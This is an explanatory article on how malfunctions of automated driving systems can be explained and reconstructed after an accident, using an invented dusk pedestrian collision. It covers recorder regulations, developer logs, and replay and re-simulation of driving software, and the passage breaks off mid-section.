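# Explaining an AI system's behaviour after the fact, and whether malfunctions in automated driving can be reconstructed

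## What explaining an automated driving system after the fact means

An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These systems rely heavily on neural networks, mathematical models that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When a vehicle with such a system does something dangerous, engineers, regulators and courts want an ex post explanation, an account given afterwards of why the system produced that output or event. These groups may want quite different kinds of explanation.

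Take an invented case. A car drives itself along a city street at dusk, at 50 km/h. A woman in a dark coat steps out between two parked vans, 30 metres ahead. The brakes engage a second and a half later, when the car has already covered almost 21 metres, and at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared it hits her at about 24 km/h. Had the same braking begun half a second sooner, the car would have stopped four metres short of her. Four questions arise:

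1. What did the vehicle do?
2. Which part of the system erred?
3. Why did that part give that output for that input?
4. Why had its developers built or trained it to do so?

The answer to question 1 consists of speeds, distances and times, and the fact that the software, not a person, was driving. The answer to question 2 might be that the object detector labelled the woman as a post for more than a second. Question 3 is then why the camera images led to that label. Question 4 is about what happened months or years before the accident. Perhaps the training images showed few people in dark clothes at dusk, or perhaps the engineers had set the car to ignore doubtful detections so that passengers wouldn't have to put up with braking for shadows. An investigator can answer the first two questions completely without knowing the answers to the other two.

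Who was driving depends on the level of automation. The engineering society SAE defines levels from 0, which has no automation, to 5, at which no traffic situation needs a human (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which a person must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over, and from Level 4 upwards no one needs to stay in the loop (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications). At Level 2, an investigator of the dusk accident would also have to ask why the driver did not brake, while at Level 4 there may have been no driver.

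### From the sensors to the brakes

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular design as the prevailing one for automated vehicles. This design splits the driving task into stages, and learned models do more and more of the work within them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) identifies five stages. The car can store the output of each stage, and the invented accident could have started at any of them.

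| Stage | Output | How it could have delayed the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, laser (lidar) distance points, radar range and speed | In the image a dark coat barely differs from a dark van |
| Perception | A list of objects, each with a bounding box and a class label | The woman is missing from the list, or has the label "post" |
| Prediction | Expected paths of the objects | The forecast has her waiting beside the van |
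| Planning | A path and speed for the next few seconds | The plan keeps to 50 km/h |
| Control | Steering and brake commands | The brake command lags behind the plan |

An investigator who has all five outputs can check them in order to find the first one that is wrong. For this reason, Kuznietsov and colleagues judge that the source of an error is easier to trace in a modular system.

A failure cannot always be traced to a single stage. In Kapse's example it can, because a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But suppose the perception stage had listed the woman as a pedestrian with 40 per cent confidence, and the planner ignored everything below 50. Both stages would have met their specifications, and the mistake would lie in how they were combined. Ullrich and colleagues see a related problem growing as prediction and planning increasingly feed into each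 other, since what a pedestrian does next depends partly on what the car does. Every value passed between the two stages can then be permissible while the stages together still produce the wrong behaviour.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network, which turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into control commands. ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989 that Kapse describes, fed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a laser range image of 8 by 32 into a network with 29 hidden units and 46 output units, and the output set how sharply to turn. The activity of those 29 hidden units was the only thing to record between the images and the steering. Today the control stage often remains separate, so a log of the dusk accident might hold the images, the planned path and the brake command. The path would show that the network reacted late, but not whether anything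 inside it had corresponded to a pedestrian. The answer to question 2 is then trivially the network, and question 3 becomes the difficult one.

Much research has since settled on a compromise. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) traces a shift from single networks that output control commands directly to "modular end-to-end" designs, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but train them together towards a shared objective. These designs differ in how much of the data passed between the parts a person can read. In Ullrich and colleagues' comparison, a planner called NMP, from 2019, outputs three-dimensional detections and motion forecasts that anyone can check against the video. UniAD, from 2023, passes "queries" between its parts, which are lists of learned numbers for tracked objects, map elements and expected motion. Some designs pass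 only machine-readable data from part to part and produce a human-readable version on a side branch. If the log of such a car shows a box around the woman, then information about her was present in the network, but the box doesn't establish that the planning part used it.

### A trained model as a function

In either design, question 3 ends at a trained model, which is a function y = f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixel values of an image, and the output y might be a score for each class of object. The weights θ are numbers that the training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples well enough. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anyone who has x and θ can in principle recompute y step by step. Even from the complete calculation, a person can learn almost nothing about why the label was "post".

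The effect of a single weight in a neural network can depend on the rest of the input. Many units add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit with two inputs, a and b, might output max(0, 2a − 3b). If b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2. If b is 1, the same change has no effect on the output, because the sum stays below zero. The weight 2 therefore has no fixed meaning. ALVINN had about 36,600 weights, if every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Each weight in the first layer connected one input value to one hidden unit, and none of the weights stood for a kerb or a lane marking. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) write in *What's Really Different with AI?* that today's models have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which no human can comprehend without a simplified stand-in. That figure fits the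 largest language models better than anything that runs in a car, but a network a thousand times smaller is no easier to interpret.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the nonlinearity that makes these models so capable lets a small change in input cause a large change in output. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers at the security firm McAfee put a black sticker across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph speed sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated.

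An experiment like this explains input-output behaviour by showing that the sticker changed the reading, and it needs no access to the network. Explaining the inner computation would also require showing how the altered strokes came to count as an 8. Samek and Schmid (2025) make the same distinction in *Nachvollziehbare KI* ("Comprehensible AI"). Methods that work from outside relate inputs to outputs but leave the model's internal processes unexplained, and their explanations are not always faithful, meaning that they do not always match what determined the output. Newer methods examine states and processes inside the network, and some intervene in them. However, outsiders who cannot open a commercial model, including accident investigators without the manufacturer's help, can use only the outside methods.

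Kuznietsov and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call traceability. An external auditor must be able to follow the causal chain of the whole decision from input to output, and no system that relies on a black box qualifies. Taken literally, this excludes every car that uses a neural network as its detector. That is too pessimistic as a guide to accidents, because the auditor of a modular car can still follow the chain up to the detector's input and onward from its output. Only the step inside the detector, which is question 3, can't be traced.

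Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as the label "post" for these images of this woman. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Kuznietsov and colleagues place cohort explanations between the two, covering a group of inputs such as all pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. A manufacturer that must decide whether to take its other cars off the road needs to know whether they would make the same mistake, and it cannot learn this from a local explanation of one accident, however good.

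### Malfunction with nothing broken

The dusk accident may not have involved a broken part. The lens was clean, the computer ran normally, the brakes worked, and the network computed its function correctly, but that function was not good enough for the scene.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the two situations in separate standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes those faults and covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. In an insufficiency of specification, the developers failed to specify the right behaviour for some situation. In a performance insufficiency, the system does not carry out the specified behaviour well enough. ISO 21448 applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and ISO plans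 to revise it.

The draft that came before it, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives some typical causes: a function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, handles variations in sensor input poorly, or makes decisions that people do not expect. The draft explicitly covers systems that use machine learning. Often the hazard appears only under a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the weakness. In the invented case, the weakness would be poor detection of dark clothing in low light, and the triggering condition would be the woman's coat at dusk.

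Nolte and colleagues consider a similar hypothetical case, in which a pedestrian is about to step out from a row of parked vehicles. They trace the insufficiency to the specification, which did not mention hidden areas that might contain people. If learned models handle perception and decisions, the omission carries over into their training data, and one remedy is to require that the training set include labelled hidden areas. The analysis belongs to the design stage, but the same analysis after an accident could partially answer question 4 without examining the network's internals.

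The distinction between a fault and an insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the draft that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, so it reserves the term "malfunctioning behaviour" for the effects of faults. In the broader sense, a malfunction is any behaviour that violates the system's specification or a reasonable expectation of safety, whether or not a component has failed.

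Learned software is particularly prone to malfunctions of the second sort. Bahlmann, Felix and Hahn (2024) explain in *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* ("Trust in AI-Based Mobility"), a paper for the German expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, that developers define the behaviour of such software only indirectly, through the data they supply and the criteria they optimise, and that the direct link between a written specification and a written program tends to disappear. An investigator can often trace a faulty line of conventional code to the requirement behind it, but tracing an error in a trained network leads to a data set and an optimisation criterion, neither of which contains an explicit instruction to treat a woman as a post.

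### Before, during and after use

Bahlmann and colleagues sort explanations by when they are needed. During development and approval, an explanation helps developers and authorities find errors and support the safety case. During use, it helps the people on board understand what the vehicle is doing, for instance when an assistance system intervenes. After use, it helps to analyse a malfunction, either so that developers can improve the system or to settle liability for an accident. Bahlmann and colleagues assign these after-use explanations mainly to institutions and authorities, and compare them to accident analysis in aviation. The platform kept the scheme a year later, when Samek and Schmid quoted it as the mobility perspective, alongside those of medicine, justice and industry.

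The scheme concerns the purpose of an explanation, not the technique. Researchers call a method post-hoc when it runs after the model has produced an output, and developers run such methods on test images long before they sell a car. Before deployment, nobody knows which of the endlessly many possible inputs will matter. After an accident, the investigator has one input to examine, with a known outcome, provided a recorder kept it. That makes question 3 much narrower, though not easy. Bahlmann and colleagues say that humans can no longer directly trace how modern learned systems turn inputs into outputs, and that even the developers usually cannot follow it in detail. Samek and Schmid go further and call a complete explanation of a complex AI system unrealistic, and in some cases unnecessary; the available methods can explain only aspects of a model's behaviour.

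An explanation from one phase can also serve in another. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a car should log each action with an explanation, for investigators to read later. Their example is the "Molly problem", devised by researchers at ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich, in which a car with nobody in it hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. Of 296 people who answered a survey about the case, 97 per cent expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that only an accurate log of actions and explanations could help to establish the cause. With no driver or bystander to ask, investigators would depend almost entirely on what the car recorded, but the claim is still too strong. Plain records of speed, braking and camera images would show what the car did, and an unfaithful explanation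 in the log could mislead an investigator who has no witness to check it against.

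## What the vehicle records before and during a malfunction

An automated car can hold three kinds of record. The event data recorder stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and driver inputs around a crash. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the driving system was on, when it prompted a person to take over and when someone overrode it. The manufacturer's developer log records sensor data, intermediate outputs and software state. Regulators specify the first two, while manufacturers largely decide what a developer log contains.

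| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Developer log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, pedals, steering, belts, airbags, force of the impact | Changes of control, takeover requests, failures; images under new UN rules | Sensor data, object lists, planned paths, software state |
| Rate | 2 readings a second before the crash, 100 or more during it | One entry per event | Often 10 to 30 readings a second |
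| Time span | 5 seconds before the crash; 20 under a new US rule | Months of entries; 14 seconds of images | Seconds to whole journeys |
| Trigger | A sudden change of speed, or a deployed safety device | Each listed event | The manufacturer's choice |
| Retention | Until overwritten, unless locked | Until overwritten, or as national law sets | The manufacturer's choice |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the tool and a legal right | Authorities and others, as national law allows | The manufacturer |
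| Questions it can answer | Part of 1 | 1, sometimes 2 | 1 and 2, with material for 3 |

None of them contains the evidence needed to answer question 4. That evidence is in the developer's training data and design documents, which were never in the car.

### The event data recorder

The event data recorder developed from the airbag controller, and much of what it records still concerns seat belts, airbags and the force of the impact. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the international rules for it, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where many countries agree on common vehicle rules. The recorder stores speed, steering and pedal use twice a second for the five seconds before a crash.

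The regulation defines two of the entries by what a human driver does. The brake entry records whether someone pressed the pedal, and the throttle entry records the acceleration the driver requested. In the invented dusk accident the software braked, so the recorder could show an untouched brake pedal while the car slowed at 8 metres per second squared. An investigator would then have to infer the braking from the recorded speeds.

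The recorder might also have stored nothing. A recording starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, when a device such as an airbag fires, or when a system that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the woman 65 kg, hitting her at 24 km/h slows the car by less than 1 km/h. Braking takes off another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total of a little over 5 km/h, which is below the threshold. An accident that could have killed her would therefore leave no record unless the car had a pop-up bonnet that fired at that speed or the manufacturer had added a more sensitive trigger.

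When a recording exists, its sampling rate limits how precisely events can be timed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres between samples at two samples a second, and 2 metres at ten samples a second. In the dusk accident, the last three speed readings would be 50, 39 and 24 km/h, half a second apart, so the car began to brake between the first and second of these. Tyres on a dry road cannot slow a car much faster than 10 metres per second squared, so losing those 11 km/h took at least 0.3 seconds, which leaves a window of about 0.2 seconds for the start of braking. Ten samples a second would narrow the window to 0.1 seconds without any assumption about tyres. The recorder would show that braking began 0.9 seconds before the impact, but no sampling rate would reveal that the woman had stepped out a second and a half before that, because the recorder has no entry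 for anything outside the car.

The United States is lengthening the pre-crash record. Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations sets minimum requirements for cars that have a recorder, but does not oblige manufacturers to install one. For years the minimum was 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, and gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. The change increases the number of speed readings from 11 to 201, and at 20 metres per second it extends the record from the last 100 metres of road to the last 400. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the working papers behind vehicle rules, the UN's recorder group also chose ten samples a second over two in March 2026 for its next set of requirements, which it plans to finish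 in March 2027. Industry had objected to the burden, and regulators had argued that accident reconstruction needed the higher rate.

Regulation 160 requires the recorder to have room for at least three events. When the memory is full, a new event normally overwrites the oldest one, but the recorder locks events in which an airbag or a similar device deployed. The regulation omits the date, time, location and vehicle identification number, so an investigator has to match a recording to an accident by other means, such as the number of times the car had been switched on. It also leaves reading tools and access rights to national law. In the United States, manufacturers must ensure that a reading tool is commercially available, and under a 2015 federal law the data belong to the car's owner or lessee.

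### The data storage system for automated driving

The DSSAD exists mainly to establish who was driving, which the event data recorder does not do. It entered international law with UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver, on roads that bar pedestrians and separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records.

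Under Regulation 157, the DSSAD makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, begins to bring the car to a stop on its own, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and the software version in use must be identifiable. The DSSAD preserves the order of entries made within the same second, so an investigator can tell whether the driver took over before or after the collision. The time between entries is less certain because the timestamps have no fractions of a second. If the takeover request is recorded at 12:00:03 and the collision at 12:00:05, the driver had anywhere from just over one second to just under three, even with a perfect clock, and that difference may determine whether a person could have reacted.

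This answers the part of question 1 about who was driving. It answers question 2 only if a component failed and the system detected the failure. If a detector misclassifies a woman as a post, the system does not detect the error and logs no failure.

Countries differ on how long the entries are kept and who may see them. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes a request for manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car retains it. Under section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car with a highly or fully automated system stores its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.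 Traffic authorities can demand the data, as can third parties who need it to pursue a claim from the accident.

For cars that need no driver, section 1g of the same act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data including position, speed, acceleration, weather, the state of the software and commands from outside, but not camera images. The keeper must store these data in the event of an accident, a near-accident, an unplanned evasive manoeuvre or an operating fault. China also requires a DSSAD under the national standard GB 44497, which took effect in January 2026.

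The largest change is a UN regulation that covers automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that UNECE's vehicle forum approved it in June, but it is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object to the text, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The forum also prepared a parallel technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of such a text, so it does not by itself require anyone to record anything on American roads.

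The new regulation keeps the time-stamped entries and adds continuous data around a triggering event such as a collision, including vehicle motion and sensor information. A correction from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In the dusk accident, the woman stepped out about 2.4 seconds before the impact, so the images would cover everything from the moment she appeared. The recorder group has also agreed on a definition of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). With a list of detected objects as well as the images, an investigator could see a woman in the picture and a post on the list, and so answer question 2 without the manufacturer's log.

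Whether that works depends on what triggers the recording. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by the associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, points out that the new rules base their reporting thresholds on the triggers of event data recorders. If the images depend on the same 8 km/h threshold, the car might store none of the dusk accident. The associations are concerned that in lorries, a trigger that responds to sudden deceleration fires too often for a memory that has to last several months. A threshold low enough to detect a collision with a pedestrian would make that problem worse, so a sensor that detects contact with a person would be a better solution.

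Access to DSSAD data should become easier, because draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the car or elsewhere. In February 2026 the recorder group had not yet decided whether the storage must withstand fire.

### The developer log

Engineers keep developer logs to improve their software. In a modular system, these logs can contain the timestamped output of every stage, which is enough to answer question 2. To answer question 3, the logs would also need to contain the exact input the detector received.

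That input is enormous. Take a car with eight cameras of 8 megapixels each, running at 30 frames a second. A common video format stores brightness for every pixel and colour at a quarter of the resolution, which comes to 1.5 bytes a pixel:

8 × 8,000,000 × 30 × 1.5 = 2.88 billion bytes a second

This is about 2.9 gigabytes a second, or more than 10 terabytes an hour, not counting laser or radar data. Manufacturers therefore have to choose what to compress, when to record and what to delete long before anyone knows which moments will matter.

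Vehicles commonly use a ring buffer, a memory in which new data continually replace the oldest until a trigger causes the computer to save the contents. A buffer of 64 gigabytes would hold 22 seconds of the uncompressed images. Compressing the video to a hundredth of its size extends that to 37 minutes but loses some detail.

An object list with a hundred objects at 100 bytes each, recorded ten times a second, takes up 100 kilobytes a second, almost 29,000 times less than the images. A car could store its object lists for a whole day of driving in a few gigabytes. In a modular car, the evidence for question 2 therefore needs little storage, provided some images are also kept to check the list against, while the evidence for question 3 needs a lot. An end-to-end system may have no object list to store, and its network's inner values can take up more space than the images. There is little need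 to store those values, though, because anyone with the exact input, the weights and the network's earlier state can recalculate them.

In most cases only the manufacturer can interpret the data a vehicle records. Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the research company TRL for Britain's transport ministry, conclude that an investigation will depend on whether investigators can obtain, search and interpret data from commercially sensitive technology. They expect that the manufacturer will probably do the work of finding the causes even when a regulator leads the investigation. The company that may be at fault would then select and interpret the evidence. Arnold and Perren propose an independent authority for serious cases, modelled on those for aviation, shipping and rail, with powers to collect evidence itself. The authority could then obtain the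 files, but it would still need someone who understands the manufacturer's proprietary data format.

### Information that is lost for good

Raw camera frames are usually the first data to be discarded. Video compression removes detail that people hardly notice but that a neural network may respond to. If a detector mislabelled a pedestrian during the drive but labels her correctly when an engineer runs it on the compressed video, the engineer cannot tell whether compression removed the cause of the error or the cause lay elsewhere.

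Many driving networks also carry information over from earlier frames, for instance to keep track of a person who disappears behind a van. The output then depends on an internal state as well as on the current image. A very simple network of this kind might update its state h with each new input x by the rule

h(t) = 0.9 × h(t−1) + 0.1 × x(t)

If the log does not include the starting value of h, the engineer has to guess it. At 30 frames a second, the error from a wrong guess shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original size after one second, because 0.9 to the power of 30 is about 0.04. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, 12 per cent of the error would remain after seven seconds. In real networks the error doesn't shrink this evenly, and a single early frame may decide whether the car keeps tracking an object at all. Saving the state at the start of each recording would remove the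 need to guess.

Exact timing is harder to preserve. Cameras, laser scanners and radar measure at different moments, and the computer may record when a measurement arrived instead of when it was made. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts an object's recorded position by a metre. The order of arrival also matters. If a new object list arrived a few milliseconds late, the planner may have used the previous one.

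An investigator also needs the software version that was running at the time of the accident. Arnold and Perren note that updates can change how an automated vehicle behaves, whereas a conventional car rarely changes after approval. If a car installs an update the night after an accident, it no longer contains the network that made the mistake. The version number that Regulation 157 requires is useful only if the manufacturer has kept the weights for that version.

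Most records don't include near misses. If the car in the dusk accident had braked in time, the detector could still have mistaken the woman for a post for most of a second. But an event data recorder would have stored nothing, because even the hardest braking on a dry road changes the speed by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, too little to trigger it. Arnold and Perren regard near misses as an opportunity to learn before someone is hurt. The UN group has discussed recording them, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 the group still wanted to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording it would contribute to safety. Germany's section 1g already requires near misses to be recorded for driverless vehicles, though without images an investigator may not learn what the car nearly hit.

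### How accurate the surviving traces are

Investigators often fall back on data stored for other purposes, such as fault codes, emergency-braking logs or pictures from driver-assistance cameras. *Methoden zur Extraktion und Verwendung von Systemkamera- und Sensor(fusions)-Daten für die Verkehrsunfallrekonstruktion* ("Methods for Extracting and Using System Camera and Sensor (Fusion) Data for Traffic Accident Reconstruction"; Böhm, 2021) examines such data from three real accidents: a motorway crash of a BMW M4 with boosted engine power, a Tesla Model S that collided with oncoming traffic, and another Model S that hit a motorcyclist at a junction. Camera images were available only in the motorcycle case. Böhm supplemented the cases with tests, including emergency braking by an Audi A4 and a Tesla Model X.

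The three cars contained a wide range of useful data, but Böhm found it difficult or impossible to give reliable error margins, because nobody had designed the data for reconstruction. For example, a logged speed may come from the wheels. If the wheels turn 10 per cent too slowly under hard braking, a car travelling at 20 metres per second appears to be doing 18. Small errors also add up when an investigator calculates positions from speeds. A constant error of 1 km/h puts the car 1.4 metres out of place after 5 seconds and 5.6 metres after 20. The longer American record shows more of the approach, but positions calculated back from the point of impact become less certain the further back they go.

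Böhm argues that even with an event data recorder, the margins of error are so wide that investigators can hardly ever prove that a faulty intervention by the anti-lock brakes, stability control or active steering caused an accident. They then tend to blame the driver by elimination, so Böhm distrusts the common claim that human error causes 90 per cent of accidents. This suspicion is plausible, though nobody can say how many technical faults are counted as human error. The same elimination no longer works for an automated car, since there may be no driver to blame.

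Camera images improved reconstruction the most. Böhm's method aligns what the car's sensors detected over time with an exact three-dimensional survey of the accident site, so that an investigator can compare the detections with the physical traces. If a pedestrian stood at a measured spot but is absent from the sensor data, that would point to the perception stage, which answers question 2. The method was very slow in 2021, but Böhm expected AI to speed it up considerably.

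### Proposals for richer recorders

Böhm concludes that future event data recorders should store camera data, and outlines a "forensic event data recorder" that would. The UN's 14 seconds of images partly meet this recommendation. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka had already made a more ambitious proposal in 2017. They called for every robot and autonomous system to have an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, that would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state. They considered this record necessary for accountability, because without it an investigator may be unable to find out why a robot acted as it did.

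Continuous recording would avoid the problem of triggers and capture near misses, but a car would have to store far more data than an aircraft does. An airliner's flight data recorder retains at least 25 hours of measurements, while 25 hours of uncompressed images from the eight cameras would fill about 259 terabytes. It is also unclear which part of a neural network's internal state would be relevant. A conventional planner can log the options it rejected and the score it assigned to each, in a form an investigator can read. A log of a network's internal values would preserve its state without explaining it. A realistic black box for a car would store object lists and plans continuously, and save images and the network's state only around unusual events.

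Manufacturers object even to more modest recorders. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that the draft technical regulation would let "authorized entities" read DSSAD data without defining who they are or what legal process they must follow. It also objected to showing some of the data, including locations, on the car's own display. It listed the infrastructure for DSSAD data among the main costs and noted the draft's own statement that cost figures are lacking. The Alliance gave no figures either, and it still supported adopting the regulation.

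The Alliance also objects that DSSAD data, together with safety documents and incident reports, would form an extensive body of evidence that opponents in American lawsuits could demand to see. This is a weak argument against recording, because recorders exist partly to provide evidence of mistakes. The privacy objection is stronger, and it applies to more people than the Alliance mentions, since a car's exterior cameras also film passers-by who never agreed to it. Regulators could protect them by requiring cars to store object lists without images. But an investigator of the dusk accident would then find a post in the list and have no image to show that the system had mistaken a woman for one.

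## Re-running the software on the recorded data

If the developer log contains the software's inputs, engineers can run the same software on them again. In such a replay, they can repeat the malfunction at a desk, pause at any moment and inspect the intermediate results. The replay shows what the software does with the inputs it received on the road. To find out how the accident would have gone if the car had acted differently, engineers need a re-simulation, in which the software's actions change what happens next.

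### How a replay works

A replay has four steps:

1. Restore the software. The engineer installs the version that drove the car, with the same weights and settings, preferably on the same type of computer.
2. Load the internal state, such as the objects the software was tracking and the path it had last planned.
3. Feed in the recorded inputs, in the original order and at the original intervals.
4. Compare the new outputs with the recorded ones.

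If the outputs match, the engineer has reproduced the malfunction. If they don't, either the log is incomplete or the set-up differs from the car's.

Suppose that in the dusk accident the detector labelled the woman as a post for 1.4 seconds. Replaying the detector alone on the recorded images should return "post" for the same 1.4 seconds. Replaying the planner alone on the recorded object list should return a plan to pass a post beside the road at 50 km/h, which is reasonable for a post. These results point to the detector as the source of the fault, which answers question 2. They don't answer question 3, but the engineer can now reproduce the failure on demand, which helps because many methods for answering question 3 have to run the network repeatedly.

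Even a complete log may not show which inputs the software used for a particular output. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's modules publish messages on a shared channel, and the planner takes one message of each kind whenever it starts a new calculation. A recording of the channel contains all the messages but no record of which ones the planner took.

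DeFT works out by elimination which messages the planner used for each plan. The planner cannot have used a message that appeared after the plan did, and it cannot have started before the message that triggers it. It probably used the newest message of each kind, though channel delays sometimes made it use an older one. It never used a message older than the one it had used for the previous plan. DeFT then runs the planner on the reconstructed inputs in sequence, which rebuilds the planner's internal state, and measures how far each new path lies from the recorded one.

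DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 recorded plans, or 97 per cent. When Huai and colleagues instead re-ran the whole simulated drives, an average of only 1,116 plans matched. Every message in these drives was recorded, so DeFT would probably reproduce a smaller share of the plans from a real car's log, which would have gaps.

An alternative is to store the exact state of a software component at the moment of failure, as in a 2016 method described by Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. An engineer can then load that state and step through the code line by line, without replaying the minutes before the failure. This works only if the developers built this capability into the software beforehand.

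### Why a replay may not reproduce the failure

A driving computer runs many tasks, or threads, at once, and small differences in their timing can change the outcome. Huai and colleagues found that the planners of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source system, always give the same output for the same input, but the messages that have arrived when the planner starts can vary between runs. They ran one simulated scenario 20 times with the same software, with a vehicle waiting at a red light ahead of the car. In 16 runs the car stopped behind the vehicle. In the other four it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the vehicle.

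Some programs also use random numbers, for example to generate candidate paths. A computer calculates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a replay with the same seed produces the same candidates. Without that seed, the replay may never generate the path that the car took. Internal state missing from the log, discussed in the previous section, has a similar effect.

The most obscure cause is arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each addition. In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, the order of the additions can therefore change the sum:

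(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and part of the excess remains after the second addition. In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5. The final results of the two lines differ by about 0.0000000000000001.

Suppose the three numbers are contributions to a detector's score for "pedestrian", and the car brakes if the score exceeds 0.6. It brakes with the first order of addition but not with the second. A double-precision score will hardly ever lie close enough to the threshold for this to happen, but networks in cars often calculate with shorter numbers to save time. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If a detector scores a hundred objects 30 times a second, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three scores a second will lie within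 0.0005 of the threshold. Most of these will belong to objects that don't matter, but one may determine whether the software starts to track a person, and from then on the two runs have different object lists and plans.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors each time, provided the order of execution stays the same. The order can change when the computer spreads the work over several processor cores or a graphics chip, or when engineers compile the program with different settings. Chance and colleagues mention a debugging tool called rr that avoids the problem by running all threads on a single core. This makes runs repeatable, but if the car's computer used many cores, the repeated run may differ from the one on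 the road, which the engineer can check only by comparing its outputs with the recorded ones.

### When the car's actions change the scene

The recorded inputs in a replay stay the same whatever the software does. Suppose an engineer replays the dusk accident with an improved detector that recognises the woman at once, and the software orders full braking after 0.1 seconds. One second after she stepped out, the real car would have slowed to 24 km/h and would be about three metres behind its recorded position. But the next recorded image still shows the street from a car travelling at 50 km/h. The replay ends with the same images of the impact, even though a car braking this way would have stopped well before reaching her.

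In a re-simulation, a simulator calculates where the braking car would be and what its sensors would measure from there. It passes these measurements to the software, moves the car as the software responds, and repeats the cycle many times a second. Only this kind of run can show whether a different decision would have avoided the crash.

The stopping-distance formula is enough to re-simulate one car braking in a straight line. The earlier calculation that braking half a second sooner would have left four metres to spare was a re-simulation of this kind. It assumed that the woman would have moved as she did in the accident and that no one else was involved. If she might have jumped back on hearing the brakes, or another car was following closely, the engineer also has to model how she or the other driver would have reacted, which the log does not record.

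### Replacing one module's output

Engineers can use re-simulation to find which module produced the error. They replace one module's output with the correct output, leave the rest of the software unchanged and run the scene again. If the crash no longer happens, that module's original output was necessary for it.

Suppose that in the dusk accident the object list shows a post for the first 1.4 seconds and a pedestrian after that, and that the planner and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond. There are 30 metres between the car and the woman, and the car needs 12.1 metres to stop once it brakes.

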